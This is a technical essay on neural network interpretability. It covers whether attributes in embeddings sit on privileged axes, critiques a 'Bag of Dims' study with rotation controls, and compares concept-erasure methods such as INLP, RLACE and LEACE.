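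The groups corresponded to turning left, turning right, driving straight slowly and driving straight fast. Assigning each scene to its most active group identified the planned route (left, right or straight) 98.3% of the time. The rates were 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. These figures imply that between 78% and 89% of scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been correct that often.

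More importantly, the model receives the planned route and the car's recent motion as inputs. Features that respond to either input will be active together even if they have different functions. To separate these effects, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with every combination of three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for 18.5%. The route and motion history accounted for the remaining two thirds, so the groups probably reflect mostly those two inputs rather than what the model computed from the image.

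When researchers cannot vary the inputs in this way, they can measure how much grouping the suspected cause would produce on its own. *Spontaneous Activity in the Visual Cortex is Organized by Visual Streams* (2017) found four groups of brain regions whose activity varied together. Neighbouring regions might do so because they are close. Modularity measures how much stronger the links are within groups than chance would predict. Grouping the regions by distance alone gave a modularity of about 0.20, while grouping them by activity gave 0.50. The groups also differed, so distance could not fully explain the activity-based groups.

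Shuffling provides a baseline for chance, but what to shuffle depends on the claim:

- **Clusters of inputs match an attribute.** Shuffle the labels among the inputs and match them with the clusters again, keeping the better matching each time.
- **Dimensions form groups.** Shuffle each dimension's values separately, which removes every real correlation, and repeat the clustering. With 768 dimensions and 100 inputs, about a hundred pairs would have correlations stronger than 0.35 by chance.
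- **Dimensions form groups because they encode the same attributes.** Shuffle the labels, keeping all the labels of one input together, then recalculate the scores and cluster again. Correlated dimensions will still have similar scores, because they pick up the same accidental differences. Groups that survive the shuffling are therefore not evidence of a shared attribute.

Naming the groups also needs a control. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares 510 clusters of tokens in context with sparse-autoencoder features. For 259 of the clusters, it finds a feature that is active in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. Most of these features are active in less than 5% of contexts from random clusters. This shows that the features are specific, but the feature for each real cluster was selected from many. Repeating the search for every random cluster would show how often some feature reaches 80%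 by chance.

Even a group that passes these tests depends on the choice of axes. In the duplicated code (*n*, *n*, *a*, *b*), the first two dimensions form a perfect group. Rotating those two axes by 45 degrees gives (√2*n*, 0, *a*, *b*), in which the first dimension encodes number and the second is always zero. The rotation removes the group but leaves every distance between words unchanged.

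## How the choice of axes changes the answer

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions. Singular words are centred on (−2, 0) and plural words on (2, 0), and other properties of the words scatter them around these centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The first dimension then separates singular from plural well, and the second is useless for telling them apart.

Rotating the whole embedding by an angle θ moves the plural centre to (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ) and the singular centre to the opposite point. The scatter is the same in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change it. A threshold at zero on the first dimension classifies a share Φ(2 cos θ) of words correctly, and the same threshold on the second classifies Φ(2 sin θ) correctly.

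| Rotation | First dimension | Second dimension | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 15° | 97.3% | 69.8% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 45° | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Number occupies one dimension at 0° and is spread evenly over both at 45°, although the words keep the same positions relative to each other. With more dimensions, a rotation can also put any attribute that is readable along one direction on a single coordinate, or spread it evenly over all of them. The concentrated code (*n*, *a*, *b*, *c*) and the mixed code, which needs all four dimensions, are the same embedding, apart from a doubling of scale, written along two sets of axes.

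The number of dimensions that hold an attribute depends on the basis, the set of axes used to write the embedding. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that, in the axes fastText uses to store its vectors, about ten dimensions were enough for a typical grammatical attribute. If a two-valued attribute can be read along one direction, a suitable rotation would reduce the number to one.

Rotating the embeddings changes the predictions of some probes but not others. Rotating the embeddings and a probe's weights together changes neither the weighted sums nor the sum of squared weights, so a linear probe trained with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions in every rotated basis. An L1 penalty does depend on the axes. For a weight vector of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the vector lies along one of 100 axes, but 10 if it spreads evenly over all of them (100 weights of 0.1).

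### When a basis is privileged

A basis is privileged if the model's architecture or training treats its axes differently from arbitrary directions. The clearest cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same point is first rotated by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the inputs to ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, even if the output is rotated back.

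In a transformer, this applies to the neurons inside each layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. It doesn't apply in the same way to the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Layers read from this sum and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream, and the matrices to match, changes the model's coordinates but not its behaviour.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces a model's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units are fixed at their averages. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, which is what the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to the MLP's nonlinearity. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the matrix that maps the neurons to the output also reduces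 the number of dimensions.

Normalisation is a weaker cause. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of all coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Subtracting the average singles out one direction, the one with equal weights on every axis, but once the average is zero, dividing by the spread treats all directions alike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts the separate gains as an obstacle to rotating the coordinates without changing the model's output. In a trained model, though, one can remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the next matrix, as McCann (2026) does in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

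The third cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves in proportion to the gradient, whichever axes are used. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For a gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's first step is (−0.1, −0.1). If the first axis runs along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and the step is (−0.1, 0), which is (−0.095, −0.032) in the original axes. With Adam, two runs that differ only in their axes therefore produce different models.

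Unusually large values in a few coordinates are evidence that training privileges the residual stream's axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured this effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* using kurtosis, which, for values centred on zero, is the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average square. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, which is what arbitrary axes should give. Adding a single value of 20 to 1,279 values from a standard normal distribution raises it to about 74. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

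Elhage and colleagues then tried to remove the cause of the large values. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike made no difference. They also trained two models in which random rotations separated the residual stream's axes from those in which the layers compute. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the large values disappeared from the residual stream. They appeared in the layers' own axes when all layers shared one rotation, but only traces remained when each layer had its own. The researchers concluded that transformers do not need a privileged basis and that the Adam optimiser was the most likely cause of the one they acquire.

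Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam but stayed near that value with SGD, which needed roughly 16 times as many steps to learn as much. This is good evidence about large values in a small model, but it doesn't show that attributes line up with the axes, because a coordinate can be very large and carry no information about any particular attribute.

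### The Bag of Dims study

Nalagatla (2026) argues in *Bag of Dims* that each stored dimension of a transformer works as an independent yes/no register, whose sign carries content and whose size carries confidence. If so, researchers could read attributes directly from the stored axes without training probes or looking for better directions.

In the main experiment, Nalagatla fed four language models every token in their vocabularies, one at a time and without context, and recorded each model's residual stream at one layer. Nalagatla then compared 50 hand-picked tokens from each of 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and code, with the full vocabulary. Each dimension's score is the balanced accuracy of predicting category membership from its sign, using whichever polarity works better. For a yes/no rule like this, balanced accuracy equals AUC.

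To combine dimensions, the method keeps those that score at least 0.75, or at least 0.70 if none reaches 0.75, and counts how many have the expected sign, giving each dimension one vote. A separate search without labels starts from 1,500 random tokens, finds each one's 20 nearest neighbours by sign agreement, and defines a feature as all the dimensions on which the neighbours agree.

| Model | Dimensions | Best single dimension (AUC) | Combined votes (AUC) | Dimensions per feature found without labels |
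|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.801 | 0.980 | 897 (35%) |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.772 | 0.975 | 609 (24%) |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.844 | 0.993 | 1,488 (36%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.792 | 0.978 | 2,826 (55%) |

Picking the best of many useless dimensions does not explain these scores. The best dimension for a random set of 50 tokens rarely scored above 0.64 to 0.69, depending on the model, while the lowest-scoring real category reached 0.70 to 0.76. In untrained copies of three of the models, the best dimensions averaged 0.60 to 0.68.

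The patterns also worked on tokens in running text, though less well, with an AUC of 0.81 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.86 for Mistral. In three models, patterns such as "vehicle" matched an ambiguous word such as "train" better when the sentence used the word in the matching sense in 77% to 80% of 77 cases. In Qwen3-32B, this happened in only 60% of cases.

Nalagatla then trained linear probes on the same categories. Their average AUC was 0.9997, against 0.981 for the votes. In 99.9% of the 6,962 cases where a dimension scored above 0.7 for a category, the probe's weight had the same sign as the dimension's vote. A small neural network, which can combine dimensions in nonlinear ways, did no better than the linear probes. Nalagatla concludes that a learned rotation adds almost nothing.

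Nalagatla also altered the models as they ran, setting a category's dimensions to the opposite of their expected signs while keeping their sizes, at a late layer and at every position in the text. The models' scores (logits) for words in the category fell by 10 to 14 in Qwen 3.5-4B, 19 to 24 in Gemma, and mostly 5 to 9 in the other two models, each of which had one category that did not respond. Flipping the same number of random dimensions usually had a much smaller effect, as did flipping another category's dimensions, excluding the shared ones. Forcing the category's dimensions to their expected signs also had little effect.

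Flipping a single dimension had no effect. The scores began to fall only after roughly 200 to 500 dimensions had changed, and only near the model's output. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, flipping dimensions lowered the scores at layer 60 but not at layer 48, where detection was best.

### Readable along the axes, but still distributed

The study's own figures point to distributed encoding. A feature spread across a quarter to a half of all dimensions is not localised, even if each dimension contributes a simple vote. The score also rises from about 0.8 for the best single dimension to about 0.98 for the combined votes, which shows that the information lies in the dimensions taken together.

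Gemma's result probably depends on more dimensions than the description implies. Gemma had an average of only 1.7 dimensions per category above the 0.75 threshold. Two independent votes, each with an AUC of 0.77, give at most about 0.89 together, so they cannot explain an average of 0.975. Many weaker dimensions must have contributed too. This fits Nalagatla's figure of about 200 dimensions per category, given in a comparison of the method with a sparse autoencoder.

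The sign rule can also miss a localised category. A dimension that is positive for half the vocabulary cannot score above 0.75, even if it is positive for every animal. A dimension with a value of 5 for animals and 1 for everything else scores 0.5 because all its values are positive, although a threshold of 3 would identify animals perfectly. The scores for single dimensions are therefore a lower limit on what each one encodes.

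The 0.018 gain in AUC from a trained probe improves the ranking substantially because Qwen 3.5-4B has about 248,000 tokens. An average animal word ranks below about 4,600 non-animal tokens at an AUC of 0.981, but below only about 75 at 0.9997. The probe's lowest average AUC in Nalagatla's tests on held-out tokens, 0.9964, would still reduce the number to about 900.

### Would random axes do as well?

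These results would show that the stored axes are special only if other axes did worse, and Nalagatla did not repeat the analysis in a randomly rotated basis to check. The study's controls, which used random weights, random sets of tokens and shuffled weights, show that training creates the structure, but not that the structure follows the stored axes.

Sign votes should work on random axes because the share of matching signs estimates the angle between two vectors, and rotation does not change angles. Two vectors at an angle θ have the same sign on a random axis with probability 1 − θ/π. If an animal word lies at 75° to the average animal vector and an unrelated word at 90°, their signs match the average's on 58.3% and 50% of axes, respectively. Over 2,560 axes, chance moves these shares by only about one percentage point, so counting matching signs easily separates the two words.

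The same reasoning explains why signs alone preserve much of a model's output. Nalagatla replaced every value in the final layer with 1 or −1 and found that the model's top choice stayed the same for 38% to 63% of prompts. In any basis where a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original.

Agreement between the probe's weights and the votes is also weak evidence for special axes. If dimensions are uncorrelated within each class, the best linear weight for each one is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance, so it has the same sign as the difference. In the two-dimensional example rotated by 45°, both differences and both weights are positive, so the signs agree even though number is spread evenly over both dimensions. A probe would be evidence for special axes if it put most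 of its weight on a few dimensions and its weight became less concentrated after a rotation.

If a small nonlinear neural network does no better than a linear probe, the categories can be read along directions in the embedding space. This result doesn't show whether those directions follow the axes, because a linear probe can use any direction.

Nalagatla infers that the dimensions are independent from the low mutual information between the signs of pairs of dimensions, which averages 0.0014 bits in Qwen 3.5-4B. For weak relationships, mutual information in bits is about *r*²/(2 ln 2), where *r* is the correlation between the signs, so the typical *r* is about 0.044. That is tiny for one pair, but the effect adds up over more than three million pairs. A standard estimate of the effective number of independent dimensions, *D*/(1 + (*D* − 1)*r*²), gives 2,560/(1 + 2,559 × 0.0019), or about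 430, for Qwen's 2,560 dimensions. For Mistral, with an average of 0.0051 bits and 4,096 dimensions, it gives about 140. Pairs of random axes would also be nearly uncorrelated, because the shared variation would be spread thinly over all the axes.

Two of Nalagatla's other results come close to a test on different axes. One uses the keys and values that attention layers compute from the residual stream. Each key or value dimension is a weighted sum of all the stored dimensions, so this step mixes the axes. In Gemma, the best single dimensions still scored 0.757 for keys and 0.759 for values, against 0.763 for the stored dimensions at the same layer. In Mistral, they scored 0.850 and 0.810, against 0.844. The drop was larger in Qwen3-32B, from 0.792 to 0.744 for keys and 0.734 for values. Nalagatla takes these scores as a sign that the alignment with the axes survives the mixing, but they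 are at least as easy to explain if high scores don't require such alignment. Because the mixing matrices are trained rather than random, these results don't settle whether alignment is needed.

The other is a copy of the toy network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. It compresses inputs *x* with a matrix *W* and reconstructs them from *W*ᵀ*Wx*. Rotating the compressed layer by a matrix *R* replaces *W* with *RW*. Because (*RW*)ᵀ(*RW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*, the network's output stays the same, so the architecture gives no special meaning to any set of axes. Nalagatla's sign test still recovered 23 of the 24 features stored in one such 20-dimensional layer.

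The study's evidence about neurons has a similar problem. Nalagatla ranked a layer's 9,216 MLP neurons by how well the signs of their output weights matched a feature, then took the majority sign among the top 200 for each dimension. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the majority matched the feature on 78.6% of its dimensions. But selection alone can produce such a match. For a feature of 900 dimensions, the best 200 of 9,216 neurons with random signs would each match on about 54% of dimensions, and their majority would match on about 87%. The matches with single neurons are better evidence, since about 6% of features had a neuron that matched on more than 70% of the dimensions, while random weights produced none. Even so, a match in signs mostly reflects the angle between two vectors.

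The sign flips in running models show that the sign patterns matter to the output. But reversing hundreds of coordinates that agree with a category's pattern also moves the activation a long way against the category's direction, and such a move would change the output whichever axes were used. Forcing the dimensions to their expected signs does not isolate sign from size either, although Nalagatla intends it to. If 90% of the coordinates already have the expected sign, reversing those changes 90% of the coordinates, while forcing the expected signs changes only 10%.

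### The rotation control

The deciding test is to repeat the whole analysis on randomly rotated axes:

1. Subtract each dimension's average and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Fill a square matrix with independent draws from a bell curve, then adjust its columns until they are at right angles and have length 1. This gives a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, which makes no difference here.
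3. Multiply every embedding by the matrix and repeat every step of the analysis, including the choice of thresholds, polarities and best dimensions, on the same training and test inputs.
4. Do this for many random rotations and compare the per-dimension profile of the stored axes with the range of rotated profiles.

The rescaling matters because of outlier dimensions. Suppose 1,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and one more has a standard deviation of 50 and is unrelated to the attribute. A rotation spreads the outlier over all the axes and adds about 2.5 to the variance of each. This would reduce a correlation of 0.3 between an axis and the attribute to about 0.16, so the rotated axes would seem to encode the attribute less well than the stored axes, even if the attribute had never been aligned with the stored axes.

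The invented embeddings A and B show what the control can reveal. Both have 768 dimensions and separate two classes equally well, but A has a small gap between the classes in every dimension, while B has a large gap in ten. The table gives the balanced accuracy of single dimensions. It omits the rescaling because the noise in both embeddings is the same in all directions.

| | Best dimension | Median dimension |
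|---|---|---|
| A, stored axes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| B, stored axes | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| A or B, random axes | about 0.69 | about 0.54 |

After a random rotation, the two profiles are the same, apart from chance differences. Before the rotation, B is more concentrated than it would be on random axes, and A is more evenly spread.

The embeddings and any direction under study must rotate together. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that a behavioural direction's effect was concentrated in about half the coordinates and vanished under rotation. However, they rotated only the direction, not the activations, which weakens the inference.

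de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, carried out the control properly on 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, they found the single axis that correlated best with it on training data and measured the correlation on new data. They did this for the stored axes, for ten random rotations and for a rotation trained to make the match as good as possible. They also standardised the dimensions and left out the first token of each text, whose huge activations had distorted the results.

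The stored axes did slightly better than random ones. The advantage in correlation was 0.018 for grammaticality, 0.038 for the endings of invented words, 0.046 for whether a word belongs to a category, 0.054 for sensory ratings of words and 0.032 for emotional ratings. Depending on the target, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed the advantage.

The best rotation did much better than the stored axes for all these attributes. de Varda and colleagues also trained one rotation for all 16 tasks at once, and its axes reached average correlations of 0.58 to 0.78. The correlation for grammaticality was 0.78, which would correspond to roughly 90% accuracy from a single axis if the values followed bell curves. Much of what looks distributed in the stored dimensions is therefore localised in another basis, and the same basis works for all these attributes.

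Their test of probe weights bears directly on Nalagatla's claim. They trained linear probes in the stored and rotated bases and again used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the weight was in a few dimensions. In every model, it was more concentrated on the stored axes than on random ones. The stored axes are therefore somewhat privileged, which supports part of the idea behind *Bag of Dims*, but they are far from the best axes for reading attributes.

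The researchers also compared models with each other and with brain scans. When they matched each dimension of one model to the most similar dimension of another, the average correlation was 0.27 on stored axes and 0.25 on random ones. When they matched dimensions to small regions of the brain's language network, the correlation was 0.065 on stored axes and 0.054 on random ones in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in another. These differences are small but consistent, with stored axes giving higher correlations in all 12 comparisons each time.

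Training accounts for most of the advantage. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage was about 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 after training. de Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual-stream dimension's behaviour may come from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it, and that Adam may encourage this by scaling each output weight's updates separately.

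Vision networks seem to have more strongly privileged axes than language models. De Varda and colleagues report that the stored axes are much closer to the best rotation in vision networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent between people's brains, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, suggest that such agreement arises because hard tasks leave few good solutions, and that functions acting on each coordinate separately extend the agreement to single units. Their theory does not predict privileged axes in the residual stream, where no such function acts.

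In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help performance by training 180 small image classifiers either to match a reference network's axes or to avoid them. The networks trained to match them were more accurate. But the measure of alignment also reflects how similar the networks' representations are overall, so the networks trained to avoid the axes may have lost useful information rather than storing it along other axes.

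The strongest evidence against shared axes in language models comes from McCann, who compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. For each pair, McCann fed both models the same text and calculated the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed completely on another, but after this rotation it worked almost as well as on its own model. The rotations' distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of the value expected for random rotations, √(2 × 512) = 32, and their eigenvalues were also consistent with random rotations.

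McCann concludes that each model stores the same information along randomly rotated axes. But the two measurements supporting this conclusion would look almost the same if the models used identical axes in a different order. Shuffling 512 dimensions usually leaves about one in place, which gives a distance from the identity matrix of √(1,024 − 2), or 31.97, and the eigenvalues of a shuffle are also spread almost evenly. The individual entries of the rotation matrix would distinguish the two cases, because a shuffle has a single 1 in each row, whereas the largest entry in a row of a random rotation of this size is typically about 0.14. De Varda and colleagues' method matches each dimension to whichever one fits best, so it allows for reordering, and it still finds only a small advantage for the stored axes.

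## Counting the directions that carry an attribute

Rotating an embedding changes how many dimensions an attribute seems to occupy, but not how many directions researchers must remove before no linear probe can recover it. The number of directions therefore seems to be a better measure of how spread out the attribute is. Different methods of finding this number have given answers from one to about a hundred for the same attribute in the same embedding.

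To remove a direction, take a vector *w* of length 1 that points along it and subtract each embedding's component along *w*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*

Orthogonal projection removes each embedding's component along a direction *w*. If *w* is (0.6, 0.8), the embedding (2, 1) has a component of 2 along *w*, and subtracting 2*w* leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the projection, every embedding has a value of zero along *w*, and its components at right angles to *w* are unchanged.

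### Removing one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and call its list of weights θ.
2. Remove the direction of θ from every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common value.

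In matrix form, *P* starts as the identity matrix *I*, each step replaces it with *P*(*I* − θθᵀ/θᵀθ), and the final embeddings are *Px*.

Ravfogel et al. (2020) tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. At each step, INLP trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, then removes the direction the classifier used. They applied it to thousands of words that lean towards "he" or "she". After 35 steps, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

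Two years later, some of the same researchers got a very different answer. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, introduced RLACE, which searches for the projection that does the most harm to the best possible classifier:

min over θ, max over *P*, of Σ ℓ(*y*ₙ, θᵀ*Px*ₙ)

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss on example *n*, whose label is *y*ₙ, and *P* removes a fixed number of directions. The algorithm alternates between adjusting θ to lower the total loss and adjusting *P* to raise it. It also allows matrices that remove a direction only partly, to make the search tractable.

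On GloVe, removing a single direction with RLACE reduced accuracy to almost 50%. The table shows the results for BERT embeddings of short biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
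| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

The same study applied RLACE to the raw pixels of face photographs, 2,500 numbers per image. Removing one direction reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for smiles, glasses or beards to within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the more common answer. A smile changes many pixels, so these real images, like the mixed code, encode an attribute across many dimensions but along only one direction.

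### The same puzzle in GPT-2

Fabien Roger found this discrepancy in activations from the middle of GPT-2, an early large language model, for sentences about men and women. Removing the direction of a trained classifier reduced a new classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed the text that GPT-2 wrote. Removing the direction found by RLACE reduced accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The two directions were about 53 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.6). Roger saw the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics.

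The classifier's direction separated the groups most cleanly, while RLACE's direction had the largest difference between them. The initial report reversed these results because Roger had swapped the titles of two plots, and was later corrected.

INLP's first author replied that the discrepancy had surprised the INLP team too. RLACE had started as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but this turned out to be true only for some objectives, such as removing correlation, and not for classification. The first author added that INLP needs many steps even on its training data, so a failure to generalise cannot explain the discrepancy.

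The direction that best separates two classes is not always the direction in which their averages differ. Roger later credited this explanation to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022).

### Clean separation and large difference

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with plural words centred on (1, 1) and singular words on (−1, −1). Within each class, the values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The second dimension therefore separates the classes more reliably, and the best linear classifier, which is almost never wrong, gives it 100 times the weight of the first.

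Removing its direction, (1, 100), leaves the perpendicular direction, (100, −1), which is nearly the same as the first dimension. Along this direction, the class centres lie at about 0.99 and −0.99, and the standard deviation is about 1. A new classifier is therefore right for Φ(0.99), or 84%, of words. INLP needs a second step, which removes the only direction left and all other information with it.

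The difference between the class means points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (1, −1), along which both classes are centred on zero, so a linear probe gets 50% accuracy after one step. The cosine similarity between the two removed directions is 0.71, not far from the 0.6 in GPT-2.

INLP takes more steps when there are more noise levels. In a three-dimensional version with centres at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) and variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, accuracy falls from 100% to 99.9%, then 81%, then 50%. When both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, an ideal INLP takes one step for each distinct noise level among the bell curve's axes along which the centres differ. The number of steps therefore depends on the shape of the noise, and errors in estimating each classifier from limited data add more. In principle, INLP could take 768 steps in a 768-dimensional embedding to erase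 an attribute that one well-chosen projection would remove.

The best direction for reading an attribute can be even further from the direction in which the attribute changes the embedding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular, but they must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

### Making the class means equal

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed, removes the difference between the class means directly. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means, then *w* = μ₊ − μ₋ and

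*x*′ = *x* − *w*(*w* · *x*)/(*w* · *w*)

On the GloVe gender data, one such projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 steps to do the same. With gender-neutral words as a third class, two projections reduced accuracy to 34.2%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

INLP's extra steps improved word-similarity scores mostly by removing dimensions, whatever those dimensions contained. After 35 steps, the correlation between GloVe similarities and people's judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 by following one mean projection with 34 random ones, and 0.447 with random projections alone. INLP also disturbed the embedding more, changing 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of a random sample of words, compared with 8 for mean projection.

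*LEACE* (2023) proves that an attribute is linearly erased if and only if all its classes have the same mean embedding. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean. If the means are equal, the probe's average output is the same for every class, whatever its weights, and it cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including those used to train logistic regression and support vector machines. If the means differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

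The theorem shows that removing one direction is enough to erase any yes/no attribute that a linear probe can read in this sense, whether the attribute sits in one dimension or in all of them. The count is one even for random labels on a finite dataset, because the average embeddings of the two label groups will never be exactly equal. The number of directions therefore can't show whether a yes/no attribute is localised or distributed. The "dozens to hundreds" came from INLP, not from how GloVe encodes gender.

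*The Confidence Manifold* reports that two to eight directions carry whether an answer is correct. The study chose them by how strongly they covary with the label. The first is the difference between the means, and the others help a probe cancel noise. In nine of the models, the difference between the means alone gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91, and the fitted subspace added only 0.03 to 0.08. The extra directions help a probe read correctness, but removing one direction is enough to erase it linearly.

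The guarantee applies to a probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose a dimension is −1 for 90% of singular words and 9 for the rest, and 1 for 90% of plural words and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet the rule "plural if above zero" is right 90% of the time. For such skewed data, Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with a multidimensional median, but this takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of dimensions.

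### Erasing with the smallest change

Many different projections make the class means equal. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least on average:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average embedding. *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in all directions. *Q* projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

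*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* (*c* · (*x* − *m*))/(*c* · *d*)

where *d* is the difference between the means and *c* is *d* multiplied by the inverse of the embedding's covariance matrix. In the two-dimensional example, *c* points along the best classifier's direction. LEACE thus measures the attribute along the classifier's direction but subtracts it along the difference between the means.

A plural word at (2, 1) lies one unit to the right of the plural centre. Mean projection moves it to (0.5, −0.5), while LEACE moves it to (0.99, −0.01), which is almost its deviation from the centre. Over all words, the average squared change is 2.51 for mean projection and 2.02 for LEACE. Any method that makes the two class means equal must produce an average squared change of at least 2.

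According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), mean projection also guarantees linear erasure, but earlier methods designed to preserve information needed for other tasks do not.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how much the methods damage BERT by removing three grammatical attributes and checking how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT did so 94.1% of the time. The "random" columns show the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

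| Attribute | INLP directions | Accuracy after INLP | Random | LEACE directions | Accuracy after LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41 values) | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech (45) | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech (12) | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. The first two rows for INLP therefore show the effect of removing almost the whole embedding, and we can learn little about syntax from them. LEACE removes few enough directions that comparing it with random removal is meaningful.

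### Attributes that need several directions

For an attribute with *k* values, the differences between the class means span at most *k* − 1 directions, because two points define a line, three define a plane, and so on. *LEACE* erased 18 parts of speech from BERT by removing 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left accuracy above the majority baseline. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted one direction per value, but one of those is always redundant.

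The number of directions is informative about the model here, because it can be smaller than *k* − 1. The three-valued code for singular, dual and plural needs two directions because its average embeddings form a triangle. If the averages lay on a straight line, one would be enough. But estimated means never line up perfectly, so a researcher has to check whether the gaps along each extra direction are larger than shuffled labels would produce.

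A cyclic attribute needs two directions, however many values it has. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, with month *j* at (cos 30*j*°, sin 30*j*°). Removing the first coordinate leaves only the sine, which takes seven values. Ten of the months then share a value with another month, so a probe can get at most 7 of the 12 right. Removing both coordinates moves all the months to the same point.

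*MAxBench* (2026) tests methods for finding the regions where language models represent days, years, countries, animals, vehicles and plants. It assumes that each region is flat or curved and has a few dimensions, and it requires that the region a method finds also fit values that were not used to find it. If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, three of them are enough to determine the plane that contains the other four. A few animals may not be enough to determine the region that contains the rest, because each new species could add another direction.

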